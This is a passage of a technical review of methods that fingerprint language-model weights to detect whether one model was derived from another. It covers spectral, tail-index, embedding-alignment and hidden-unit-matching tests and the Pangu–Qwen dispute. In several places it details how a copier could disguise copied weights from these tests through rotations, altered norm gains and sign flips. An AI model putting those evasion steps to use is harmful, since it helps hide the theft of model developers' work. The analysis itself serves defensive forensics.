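On 55 pairs built around Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the full version had an F1 score of 0.987, equivalent to one mistake, and the quick version had 0.973, equivalent to two. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are related with the share of related pairs that the method flags. Llemma scored 0.953 against Llama 2, and a copy with 70 per cent of its weights pruned scored 0.965. Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, a much smaller model cut from Llama 2, came close to the threshold at 0.889.

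Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best result on these same pairs, then applied them unchanged to 12 pairs built around two Qwen2.5 models. Both versions classified all 12 correctly, though the quick version nearly misclassified one, in which an unrelated model scored 0.6097 against a threshold of 0.61.

### Adding eigenvalues

Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use eigenvalues as well as singular values. Suppose a copier reorders the residual stream with P and applies an invertible map M between Q and K:

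Q′ = MQPᵀ and K′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀKPᵀ.

Multiplying the two in different orders gives

Q′ᵀK′ = P(QᵀK)Pᵀ,
Q′K′ᵀ = M(QKᵀ)M⁻¹.

The first product keeps its singular values because P is orthogonal. The second product, M(QKᵀ)M⁻¹, keeps its eigenvalues, because if QKᵀ sends v to λv, then M(QKᵀ)M⁻¹ sends Mv to λMv. Its singular values can change, since M need not be orthogonal. Zhang and Zheng prove the same two results for V and O.

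The nonzero eigenvalues of QKᵀ are also those of QᵀK, so the eigenvalues and singular values both describe the same query-key product. But rotating only the output of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged and generally changes its eigenvalues, which depend on how the output directions relate to the input directions. Eigenvalues also proved more useful in Zhang and Zheng's measurements, where the margin between the closest unrelated pair and the furthest related pair was 7.5 with eigenvalues alone and 3.7 with singular values alone.

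SELF takes the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight blocks and scales each list to unit length. In the original version, Zhang and Zheng trained a separate neural network for each protected model to detect whether a fingerprint belonged to it. They started with only five fingerprints per network: the protected model's own, one from a fine-tuned copy, and three from unrelated models. They created more examples from these by adding noise to the weights, deleting rows and columns, and masking entries. The trained networks scored related models above 0.9 and unrelated ones below 0.3.

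A later revision drops the network and adds up the absolute differences between two fingerprints, treating a total below 24 as a sign of descent. This is easier to check and doesn't depend on how well a network trained on five models generalizes to models unlike them. The revision also uses only Q and K, because adding V and O reduced the margin from 11.3 to 7.7. The choice of blocks mattered even more, as using the last eight instead of the first eight gave a margin of −10.3, so some unrelated pairs were closer than some related ones.

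Zhang and Zheng tested the two theorems by rewriting the weights of OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model. Reordering moved the fingerprint by 0.0049, and invertible maps moved it by at most 0.0259. Both figures would be zero without rounding error, and the larger is about 1/900 of the threshold.

They also attacked the original version by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to push its fingerprint away from its starting point. The network still recognised the model after its performance had fallen badly. The network also gave a score above 0.9 to a copy pruned by 25 per cent with SliceGPT, even though that copy predicted text worse than a much older type of network. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream before deleting anything, so this indirectly tests rotation.

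On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models, SELF was right in 99.6 per cent of comparisons and HuRef in 98.3 per cent. Zhang and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on this benchmark, which slightly inflates the result. In their other comparisons, the most distant related model was a pruned one at 23.25, just inside the threshold, and the closest unrelated model to Llama 2 was Mistral 7B at 34.5.

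The method can't detect that a model was trained to imitate another model's outputs. FuseLLM-7B's developers started from Llama 2's weights and trained the model to imitate the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B as well. FuseLLM-7B's distance was 0.44 from Llama 2, 56.5 from OpenLLaMA and 44.6 from MPT-7B. Linking it only to Llama 2 is correct under the statistical definition of independence.

A fingerprint that needs no inputs also prevents an accuser from choosing inputs that make unrelated models look alike. Zhang and Zheng searched for tokens that would make HuRef's numbers for Llama 2 7B agree with those for the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B. They repeatedly altered and recombined lists of candidate tokens and kept the best, and after 100 rounds the similarity had risen from 28 to 95 per cent. HuRef's rule for choosing tokens prevents this if a neutral party applies it. Singular values don't need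 that safeguard because they are computed without tokens.

### One number per matrix

Some fingerprints reduce each matrix to a single number and compare how that number varies from layer to layer. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use the tail index, which describes how quickly the large eigenvalues of WᵀW thin out towards the top. With the n eigenvalues in ascending order and k equal to half of n, it is

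α = 1 + k / Σ log(λᵢ / λₙ₋ₖ),

where the sum runs over the k largest. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, k is 2 and the two largest are compared with 2. The index is 1 + 2/(log 4 + log 2), or about 1.96. Multiplying all four eigenvalues by 9 changes nothing, because only their ratios count. The index is therefore exactly the same after any rotation or reordering on either side of W and after uniform scaling.

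A block has seven large matrices, so a model with 32 blocks has 224 of these numbers. For each type of matrix, Zhang and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between two models across the layers, then averaged the seven correlations. They used this average to assign each of 128 derived models to one of eight possible base models, and got 126 right.

Zhang and colleagues analyse each matrix separately, so their proof does not extend to invertible maps between V and O. For each head, a copier can multiply V by M = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) and O by the inverse of M. This makes all the singular values of that head's V equal to 1, which erases its original spectrum. The paper's tests multiplied Q or V by a single number and reordered hidden units, both of which the proof covers.

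An even simpler statistic is the standard deviation of all the entries in a matrix. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compute it for Q, K, V and O in every layer, which gives four sequences per model with one value per layer. They standardize each sequence to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then compute its Pearson correlation with the corresponding sequence from the other model. If the models differ in depth, they stretch the shorter sequence by interpolation.

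This statistic is closely related to the spectrum. The entries of a large weight matrix average about zero, so the squared standard deviation times the number of entries is close to the sum of the squared singular values. Rotating or reordering the matrix therefore hardly changes the standard deviation. Scaling the sequence also removes any factor that is the same in every layer. But a copier can multiply Q by a different number in each layer and divide K by the same number, which gives Q any sequence of standard deviations the copier chooses. Yoon and colleagues state that the method withstands linear maps and permutations, but they don't prove this or test it on rewritten weights.

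### Why independent models can look alike

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. The rest of its information describes which input directions it stretches and where it sends them, so two matrices can have the same singular values and share none of these directions.

The effect is clearest before training starts. If two developers fill matrices of this size with separate random draws of the same spread, the cosine similarity between the matrices will be close to 0, but their spectra will be almost identical. This is because the singular values of a large random matrix follow a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which depends only on the matrix's shape and the spread of its entries. The spectrum therefore mainly reflects what training did and reveals almost nothing about the random starting weights, which make two models independent in Zhu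 and colleagues' sense. In the training run that Zhang and colleagues followed, the tail indices began nearly uniform across layers and settled into a lasting pattern after about 16,000 steps.

Developers who use similar data, architectures and training settings may well arrive at similar patterns. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with several models using their own method, GhostSpec and the plain cosine of the weights:

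| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Cosine of weights | Tail index | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chinese-LLaMA 2 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, 50% pruned | Yes | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2, 70% pruned | Yes | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Llama 7B (first generation) | No | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | No | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
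| Mistral 7B | No | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Meta trained the first Llama separately, but both spectral methods rate it closer to Llama 2 than a copy of Llama 2 with half its weights pruned. No threshold on either score could get all eight models right. The cosine separates them easily, because nobody had rearranged these copies. (The GhostSpec scores for Vicuna and the two pruned copies are close to those that Wang and colleagues report for the quick version. If Zhang and colleagues used that version, its threshold of 0.61 would count three of the four independent models as related.)

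Sorting derived models among known base models is easier, since the correct base model is always on the list and only has to score highest. A method can therefore classify 98 per cent of models correctly and still give an independent model a score of 0.92.

Zhang and colleagues also used the tail indices to predict benchmark results. They estimated each model's score from the three models with the most similar indices, and the average error on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about 2 points. Some of that accuracy may come from related models in the pool of 499. But if the indices do track how well a model has been trained, two well-trained models will tend to have similar indices even if they are unrelated.

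Zhu and colleagues' permutation test also cannot calibrate a spectral fingerprint, because the reordered copies all have the same spectrum as the original and every comparison would be a tie. This invariance protects the fingerprint from reordering, but it means the investigator has to find independent models with similar training to use as controls.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, used the standard deviations to allege that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each block and uses only a few of them for any token. Upcycling means building such a model from an ordinary one, typically by copying each block's MLP into that block's experts, and then training it further. Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of misrepresenting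 the model's origins in its technical report, which describes training on 13 trillion tokens.

The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviations of the MLP matrices also followed similar curves in Pangu and Qwen. As a precedent, Yoon and colleagues showed that Qwen1.5-MoE had kept the pattern of the smaller Qwen model from which Alibaba openly upcycled it.

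Huawei denied the accusation, and there is reason to be cautious about the statistic itself. Unrelated models would have correlations near 0 if their sequences were random, but theirs range from 0.3 to 0.7. Standard deviations tend to change gradually with depth, and any two gradual trends in the same direction correlate strongly. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98. Because neighboring layers have similar values, a few dozen layers provide far fewer than a few dozen independent observations.

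Yoon and colleagues also report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute to shared training methods. Those correlations are only slightly below 0.927. With only twelve models, it is hard to say how often two companies with similar methods would reach such a value by chance.

Two later analyses agree with the accusation. Wang and colleagues found that Pangu's spectra were closest to those of Qwen2.5-14B and a model fine-tuned from it, and called this a potential connection that needed further evidence. Using the tail index, Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.91 with Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.30 for Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 for Llama 2 13B. They state as fact that Pangu was derived from Qwen2.5, but the independent models Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B score 0.92 on the same scale. All three methods summarise the size or spectrum of each layer's matrices,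 so the same similarity in training could produce a false match in all of them.

The resemblance is still unusual for models from different companies and was a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that Huawei used Alibaba's weights. Comparing directions, for example by matching rows of the attention matrices, would be more informative. A strong match would be hard to explain without shared weights, but a failed match would tell us less, because 13 trillion tokens is about 17 times the further training after which Llemma's hidden units were still recognizable. Training logs and early checkpoints would be better evidence for the defence, as in the Solar Open case.

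### Keeping the directions

Thakur and Khoury avoid the weakness of spectra by comparing whole matrix products, including their directions. For an MLP with input matrix U and output matrix D, they leave out the activation function and compute M = DU, a d × d matrix that maps the residual stream to itself. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change M, and neither does multiplying a row of U by a number and dividing the matching column of D by the same number.

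These products share one feature even across independent models. Training concentrates part of M along the identity matrix, so the block tends to shrink or enlarge each coordinate of the residual stream by a similar amount. The effect depends on the residual connection. Thakur and Khoury used this feature alone to pair every block's input matrix with the right output matrix in a 24-block network with residual connections, but they did no better than chance without those connections. The feature does not help identify ancestry, with an AUROC of 0.417.

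They therefore subtract it. The trace of M, tr(M), is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the centred remainder is

E = M − (tr(M)/d) I.

If M has the rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), its trace is 8, so centring subtracts 8/2 = 4 from each diagonal entry and leaves the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). Thakur and Khoury compute the cosine similarity between the centred matrices of every block in one model and every block in the other, pair the blocks by solving the assignment problem, and average the similarities of the pairs. Centring lowered the average similarity of independent GPT-2-type models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

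Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against the original, Vicuna scored 0.996, and Code Llama, which had much more training, scored 0.336. The highest score among seven independent models was OpenLLaMA's 0.0004. The other six scored close to 0.00004, the typical average over 32 blocks for random directions in matrices of this size. In a separate test on small GPT-2-type models, distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, and no independent or distilled model scored above 0.004. The lowest score for any derived model was 0.855, after 70 per cent pruning.

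But the directions have meaning only in the coordinates of the residual stream, which a copier can change. A rotation R turns the product M into RMRᵀ. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that this destroys the similarity, but argue that learned norm gains prevent anyone from rotating a standard model without changing its outputs. This is wrong because the next matrices can absorb the gains, and AWM makes the same mistake. A copier can also lower the similarity without a rotation. In the example, swapping the two coordinates and their gains turns the remainder into (−1, 2) and (1, 1), and its cosine with the original drops to 2/7, or about 0.29.

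### Proofs, tests and gaps

The proofs and tests for these five fingerprints cover different changes:

| Fingerprint | Proved to withstand | Tested on rewritten weights | Not tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | Nothing | Nothing | All rewritings |
| Tail index | Rotation or reordering on either side of a matrix; uniform scaling | Uniform scaling of Q and K or V and O; reordered hidden units | General maps between V and O; separate factors for hidden units; new gains |
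| GhostSpec | Maps between V and O; rotary-compatible maps between Q and K | Rotation and scaling inside heads; reordered hidden units | Rotated stream; new gains |
| SELF | Reordered stream; maps between Q and K or V and O | Reordering and maps on OPT-1.3B | Rotation alone; new gains |
| Centred remainder | Reordered and rescaled hidden units | The same | Reordered stream; new gains |

One of GhostSpec's successes in the table is weak evidence of its robustness. Wang and colleagues reordered the hidden units of the MLPs, but GhostSpec uses only the attention matrices, so its score could not have changed.

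Nobody tried new norm gains, the change that broke HuRef. They would move all five fingerprints, since a copier who replaces the gains g by g′ multiplies Q, K and V on the right by diag(g/g′), which is not orthogonal. The remedy for HuRef works here too. If the investigator first multiplies each matrix by the gains in front of it, a rotation of the stream turns the query-key product into

Q̂′ᵀK̂′ = R(Q̂ᵀK̂)Rᵀ,

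which has the same singular values and eigenvalues as the original. The value-output product behaves in the same way. With this one extra step, GhostSpec and SELF would withstand every change on Zhu and colleagues' list, as well as the maps between V and O.

Folding in the gains helps the other three less. A copier could still distort the tail indices and standard deviations with maps between V and O. The centred remainder would withstand new gains but not a reordered or rotated stream, so an investigator must find and undo the copier's reordering or rotation before using the remainder's directions.

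## Undoing reorderings and rotations before comparing

A fingerprint can use the directions in the weights if the investigator first finds and reverses the copier's change of coordinates. The vocabulary makes this possible because each row of the embedding matrix E must still hold the vector of one particular token, even after a copier reorders or rotates the coordinates. The investigator can therefore pair the two models' vectors by matching the tokens' text, and then has to find the change of coordinates that turns one model's vectors into the other's.

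### Recovering a reordering

AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, assumes that a copier changes the residual stream only by reordering its coordinates, flipping signs and multiplying everything by one number. It works as follows:

1. Keep the embedding rows of the tokens that occur in both vocabularies.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other. A column holds the values of one residual coordinate across the tokens.
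3. Solve the assignment problem on the absolute values of these cosines, which pairs the coordinates of the two models.
4. Look at the sign of the cosine in each pair. A negative sign means that the copier flipped that coordinate.
5. Apply the same reordering and flips to the first model's Q and K in every layer, and compare them with the second model's Q and K using an unbiased version of CKA.
6. Average the absolute values of the results over the layers and over Q and K.

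Suppose that, for three shared tokens, one model has the columns (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and the other has (0, −1, −3) and (1, 2, 0). The first model's first column has a cosine of 1 with the other's second column, and its second column has a cosine of −1 with the other's first. The copier therefore swapped the two coordinates and flipped the sign of one.

If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM pairs the layers by solving another assignment problem on their similarities. Zeng and colleagues found that an overlap of only about 100 tokens between the vocabularies was enough for AWM. This is plausible because two unrelated columns of 100 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, and the largest of 4,096 such cosines is usually below 0.4. In a lightly fine-tuned copy, the true pairs have cosines close to 1.

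### Why AWM uses unbiased CKA

Once the residual coordinates line up, Q and K can still look different, because a copier can turn each rotary pair through an angle. Such turns multiply Q on the left by an orthogonal matrix T. AWM therefore compares X = Qᵀ, which has one row per residual coordinate, through the matrix A = XXᵀ. After the turns, X becomes XTᵀ, and

(XTᵀ)(XTᵀ)ᵀ = XTᵀTXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so A stays the same. The investigator never has to estimate T.

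The entry Aᵢⱼ is the dot product of rows i and j of X. If B is the same matrix for the second model, then CKA, leaving aside the subtraction of means, is

Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

The diagonal entries inflate the similarity because they are squared lengths, which are always positive, so their products add up even when the models have nothing in common. For two independent 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of standard normal numbers, each diagonal entry is about 4,096 and a typical off-diagonal entry has a magnitude of about 64. The off-diagonal products in the numerator mostly cancel, but the diagonal ones add up to about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. In the denominator, the diagonal and off-diagonal entries each contribute about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. Ordinary CKA therefore gives these unrelated matrices a similarity of about 0.5.

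The unbiased version sets the diagonals to zero. Write Ã and B̃ for the resulting matrices, m for the number of rows, 1 for a column of m ones, and tr for the trace. Then

H(A, B) = [tr(ÃB̃) + (1ᵀÃ1)(1ᵀB̃1) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2(1ᵀÃB̃1) / (m − 2)] / (m(m − 3)),

UCKA = H(A, B) / √(H(A, A) H(B, B)).

The first term in the brackets is the sum of the off-diagonal products. The other two terms replace the subtraction of the means. For independent random matrices, H(A, B) is zero on average, so UCKA can be slightly negative. It ranges from −1 to 1.

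Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of this correction by counting how many standard deviations a related pair lies from the average unrelated pair. For fine-tuned copies, the average distance was 356 with unbiased CKA and 18 with ordinary CKA. For copies with long further training, it was 218 and 11. Ordinary CKA would still have caught most of these copies. But the hardest related pair to detect in their main test, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, was only 12 standard deviations away even with unbiased CKA, and a similar proportional drop would have hidden it. A radial basis function kernel raised the distance for fine-tuned copies to 527, but they kept the linear kernel because it takes less computation.

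When a copy meets AWM's assumptions, its score clearly distinguishes it from an unrelated model. Compared with Llama 2 7B, Vicuna scored 99.95 per cent and a Korean version with further training scored 96.79, while the first-generation Llama scored 0.81 and OpenLLaMA 0.71. In a larger test of 150 pairs, AWM also separated every related pair from every unrelated one. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

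### Rotations also fit unrelated models

A general rotation mixes all the coordinates, so pairing columns cannot undo it. The investigator can instead look for the rotation X that brings one embedding matrix as close as possible to the other, by minimising

‖E₂ − E₁Xᵀ‖²,

where both matrices contain only the shared tokens. This least-squares problem has an exact solution. Compute the d × d matrix E₂ᵀE₁ and replace all its singular values by 1. For instance, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (−2b, 3a) has singular values 3 and 2. Setting both to 1 leaves the map from (a, b) to (−b, a), which is a quarter turn. Mathematicians call the result the orthogonal factor of the polar decomposition.

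If the copier only rotated the stream by R, then E₂ = E₁Rᵀ, and

E₂ᵀE₁ = R(E₁ᵀE₁).

The matrix in brackets only stretches space along perpendicular directions, so the orthogonal factor is R itself. This recovers R exactly, apart from rounding, as long as the shared tokens span all d dimensions.

The same calculation also finds a rotation that raises the similarity between two unrelated models. When embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, a rotation has almost 8.4 million free angles, which can be adjusted to fit noise. With only 100 shared tokens, random embeddings of this size are so nearly perpendicular to one another that one rotation can align all 100 almost exactly with their counterparts, giving a cosine similarity close to 1. Even with 32,000 tokens, the best rotation raises the expected cosine similarity between two independent random matrices from about 0 to about 0.3.

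Because tokens have similar meanings in every model, two models trained separately on English will both tend to place related words near each other. A rotation can therefore align their embeddings better than it could align random ones. A good fit after a least-squares rotation is not evidence of descent until the investigator knows how well unrelated models fit after the same procedure.

### Turning a fitted rotation into a p-value

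*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents MDIR, a method that examines the fitted rotation itself rather than how well the embeddings agree after it. The rotation that best aligns a derived model with its parent should be close to the identity matrix if nobody has disguised the model, and close to a permutation matrix if someone has reordered the coordinates. For independent models, there is no reason for it to be close to either.

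MDIR measures how close a fitted rotation Ũ is to a permutation P with the trace tr(PŨᵀ), which is the sum of the entries of Ũ where P has a 1. The trace equals d if Ũ = P. MDIR solves the assignment problem to find the permutation that gives the largest trace, c.

The p-value comes from the distribution of the trace of a random rotation. Each diagonal entry of a random d × d rotation has a variance of 1/d, so the trace has a variance of about 1, however large the matrix is. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions typically has a trace between −2 and 2, compared with 4,096 for the identity. Large-deviation theory, which estimates the probability of very rare events, covers traces far outside that range. Zhang and Goldstein show that the probability of a trace of at least c falls off roughly as exp(−c²/2) for c up to d/2, and faster beyond that.

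This probability applies to a permutation chosen in advance, but MDIR picks the best of d! permutations. The search alone produces large traces. For two unrelated models with 4,096 coordinates, the best permutation should reach a trace of a little over 200. Without a correction, a trace of 200 would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶, and nearly every unrelated pair would look like a copy. MDIR therefore multiplies by the number of permutations:

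p ≤ d! · exp(−c²/2).

For d = 4,096, this bound drops below 1 only when c exceeds about 245, which is 6 per cent of the maximum and far below the value for an undisguised copy.

The same principle applies to every other choice in the search. MDIR searches only for permutations without signs, so a copier can weaken the match by flipping the signs of coordinates. If the copier flips half of them, the search can still match the other half, reaching a trace of about 2,048. If the copier flips all of them, Ũ becomes the negative of the identity, and the best trace for an exact copy is 0. Taking absolute values, as AWM does, prevents this. The correction must then also include the 2ᵈ possible combinations of signs, which raises the threshold for 4,096 coordinates only from 245 to about 256. An investigator who checks many layers or candidate parents must also multiply by the number of each, but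 these factors are negligible next to d!.

### How far to trust the p-value

The bound is conservative when the signal is weak, as an experiment with a new tokenizer shows. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 residual coordinates, with all-zero embeddings for the vocabulary of another model, GPT-NeoX. They then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens and compared the new embeddings with the old ones on the tokens the two vocabularies share.

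| Training tokens | Trace (maximum 896) | p-value | Coordinates matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The old alignment returned even though none of the old embeddings survived, probably because the other layers were still fitted to input in the old coordinates, so training moved the new embeddings toward them. In the first row, the trace is below the threshold of about 102 for this width, but 110 coordinates had already matched the coordinate with the same number. A random permutation has one such match on average, and the chance of 110 or more is below 10⁻¹⁷⁸. An investigator with reason to think that nobody had reordered the coordinates could have detected the relation at that point by counting matches.

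MDIR's p-value depends on the null hypothesis that every rotation is equally likely for independent models. This is harder to justify than the null hypothesis behind Zhu and colleagues' permutation test. Zhang and Goldstein prove it when the entries of one embedding matrix are independent Gaussian numbers, as they commonly are before training. For trained models, they argue that rotating the stream doesn't change the loss, so the gradient never moves the weights in that direction and the orientation set by the random start persists.

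That argument holds for plain gradient descent in a model without learned norm gains. Adam does not treat all directions alike, as the paper acknowledges, because it adjusts the step for each weight separately. Learned gains also distinguish the original axes from other directions. Two independent models might each develop a few unusually large coordinates, and the fitted rotation would then tend to match one model's large coordinates with the other's. But each matched pair can add at most 1 to the trace, so a few pairs would not bring it near 245.

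The permutation test can't give an exact p-value for MDIR's trace, because the reordered copies would all tie with the original, as they do for singular values. The evidence for the null hypothesis is therefore mostly empirical. Zhang and Goldstein trained four 291-million-parameter models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with different seeds showed no significant relation, even when trained on the same data. However, their attention matrices shared some block-shaped patterns, so the assumption of a uniformly random rotation is less accurate for these matrices than for the embeddings.

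On LeafBench, the benchmark that Zhang and Zheng used for SELF, MDIR classified every pair correctly. Any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same result. This wide range matters because the formula keeps only the leading term of the probability. An error of 1 per cent in an exponent of 30,000 would make a borderline p-value of 0.001 meaningless, but would not change the conclusion drawn from a value such as 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

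Random noise in the embeddings affects the fitted rotation much less than it affects a direct comparison, because the fit averages over many thousands of tokens. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings themselves to Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine with the original fell to 0.707, but the trace stayed at 99.2 per cent of its maximum. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.1 to 26.0 per cent, about what guessing would give on its four-choice questions, so a copier would gain nothing by adding this much noise.

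MDIR can also show how a developer rearranged a model's layers. After aligning the residual streams, it compares the value matrices of every pair of layers. For SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier model from Upstage, it recovered the documented construction, in which the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B are followed by its last 24. It also matched the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to layers of Llama 3.1 8B, namely the first six, then every third one, and finally the last two.

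### When the copier rotates the residual stream

AWM's assumptions exclude a general rotation of the residual stream, although a copier can apply one without changing the outputs. Zeng and colleagues tested their method on five rewritten models and found a similarity of 100 per cent after reorderings, sign flips, scaling and "orthogonal transformations". The last of these appears to be the rotation of Q and K that their theorem permits, which does not rotate the residual stream. The expectations below about a rotated stream come from the algebra, not from tests.

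After a random rotation, every column of the new embedding mixes all the old columns. If the old columns are roughly uncorrelated and equally long, the best cosine between an old and a new column is about 0.06 for 4,096 coordinates. The assignment still pairs the columns, but nearly all the pairs are wrong. CKA cannot correct for this, because it needs the rows of X to correspond and the rotation has mixed them. The expected score is well under 1 per cent, in the same range as the scores AWM gives models that other companies trained from scratch.

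The copier may not even need a rotation. New norm gains multiply row i of X by a factor tᵢ and leave the embedding as it was, so AWM finds nothing to undo. If the factors are unrelated to the pattern of the weights, UCKA between the original and the copy falls to about

(mean of t)² / (mean of t²).

With half the factors at 1 and half at 10, the score is about 0.6, still far above that of any independent model. But if the copier reverses the sign of half the gains and of the matching columns in Q, K and V, the mean of t becomes 0 and the score drops to about 0. Multiplying each matrix by the gains in front of it would restore the score, and the same repair works for HuRef.

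MDIR has a better chance against a rotated stream because it can recover R from the embeddings. The first p-value will not reveal the copy, since R is not close to a permutation, and Zhang and Goldstein warn that an insignificant result at this stage does not rule out a relation. Their procedure then applies the fitted rotation to the other matrices and repeats the test on the coordinates inside the attention heads. They report no trial of this on a rotated model, but in theory it should work for Q and K. With the gains folded in, Q₂ = Q₁Rᵀ, so undoing the rotation gives Q₂R = Q₁, and the next fit returns the identity. The copier could reverse the signs of Q and K together, so this step also needs absolute values. The method uses the value matrices to match layers, which is a poor choice against a deliberate copier, because the copier can multiply V by any invertible matrix and correct for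 it in O.

This second stage also answers the objection that a rotation fits any two models, because the investigator fits the rotation on the embeddings and tests it on matrices that played no part in the fit. An investigator could also get an exact p-value from the hidden units, because Zhu and colleagues' theorem allows any measure of similarity. They would estimate R from the embeddings, fold in the gains, and match the rows of G₁ with the rows of G₂R.

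Reordering the first model's hidden units does not change its embeddings, so the estimate of R stays the same and only the order of the rows changes. If the models are independent, every pairing of the rows is therefore equally likely, regardless of how well the rotation fits or what the two embeddings have in common. Neither paper tries this combination. It would detect a copy if the copier rotated the stream but kept the hidden units in order, but not if the copier also shuffled the units.

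## Matching hidden units twice and checking that the matches agree

A copier who shuffles the hidden units defeats any test that relies on their numbering. Zhu and colleagues avoid the numbering by using the link between two rows of weights in each unit. In a gated MLP, D(s(Gx) * Ux), each hidden unit has one row in the gate matrix G and one in the up matrix U. The model multiplies the results of these two rows, so a copier who moves one must move the other with it to keep the outputs the same. An investigator can therefore search for each unit's counterpart twice, once by its gate row and once by its up row, and check whether both searches find the same unit.

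### The procedure

For one block of each model, the test works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the vectors x that enter the block's MLP. Zhu and colleagues used passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. Compute Gx for every token. Each hidden unit now has a list of gate values, one per token.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every unit's list in one model and every unit's list in the other, and solve the assignment problem. Call the resulting pairing a, so that unit i of the first model goes with unit a(i) of the second.
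4. Do the same with Ux to get another pairing, b.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two pairings,

r = 1 − 6 Σ (a(i) − b(i))² / (h(h² − 1)),

and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the same t-distribution as in the position-by-position test.

The earlier test compared a single pairing with the original order (1, 2, 3 and so on). This test uses b in place of the original order. Fisher's method again combines the p-values from the blocks.

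### An example with four units

Suppose a copier takes an MLP with four hidden units, changes their order and doubles U, halving D to compensate. On a text of two tokens, the units have these values:

| Unit | Original, gate | Original, up | Copy, gate | Copy, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−2, −4) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) | (0, −4) | (−4, 2) |
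| 4 | (0, −4) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, −2) |

Matching by gate values pairs the original's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the copy's units 2, 4, 1 and 3, respectively. Matching by up values gives the same pairing, because doubling a list doesn't change its direction, so r = 1 between the two pairings. Comparing the gate pairing with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 instead gives squared differences of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and r = 1 − 60/60 = 0, so the position-by-position test would not detect the copy.

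Even when the two models are independent, the assignment pairs every unit in one with a unit in the other. Suppose matching on the gate values pairs units 1 to 4 with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, while matching on the up values pairs them with 1, 4, 3 and 2. The squared differences add up to 14, and r = −0.4. Two random pairings of four units agree completely 1 time in 24, so four units are too few for the test to be conclusive. A block of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, which makes complete agreement by chance far less likely.

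### Why rewriting leaves the agreement intact

The test handles a rotated residual stream without estimating the rotation. Zhu and colleagues did try to undo rotations by least squares, but the fitted rotation aligned independent models too. Activations make this step unnecessary. The copier's new G and U already undo any rotation of the stream and any change of norm gains, so each hidden unit computes the same gate and up values as before. If the copier also reorders the units by P and rescales them by Λ, then

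G′x′ = PGx,
U′x′ = ΛPUx,

where x′ is the input to the copy's MLP. The reordering P is the same in both lines, and cosine similarity ignores the scaling factors if they are positive.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on the rewritten versions of Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 1.5 and Nous-Hermes, where their position-based tests and HuRef's products had failed. All three scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ against Llama 2 7B, as they had before the rewriting.

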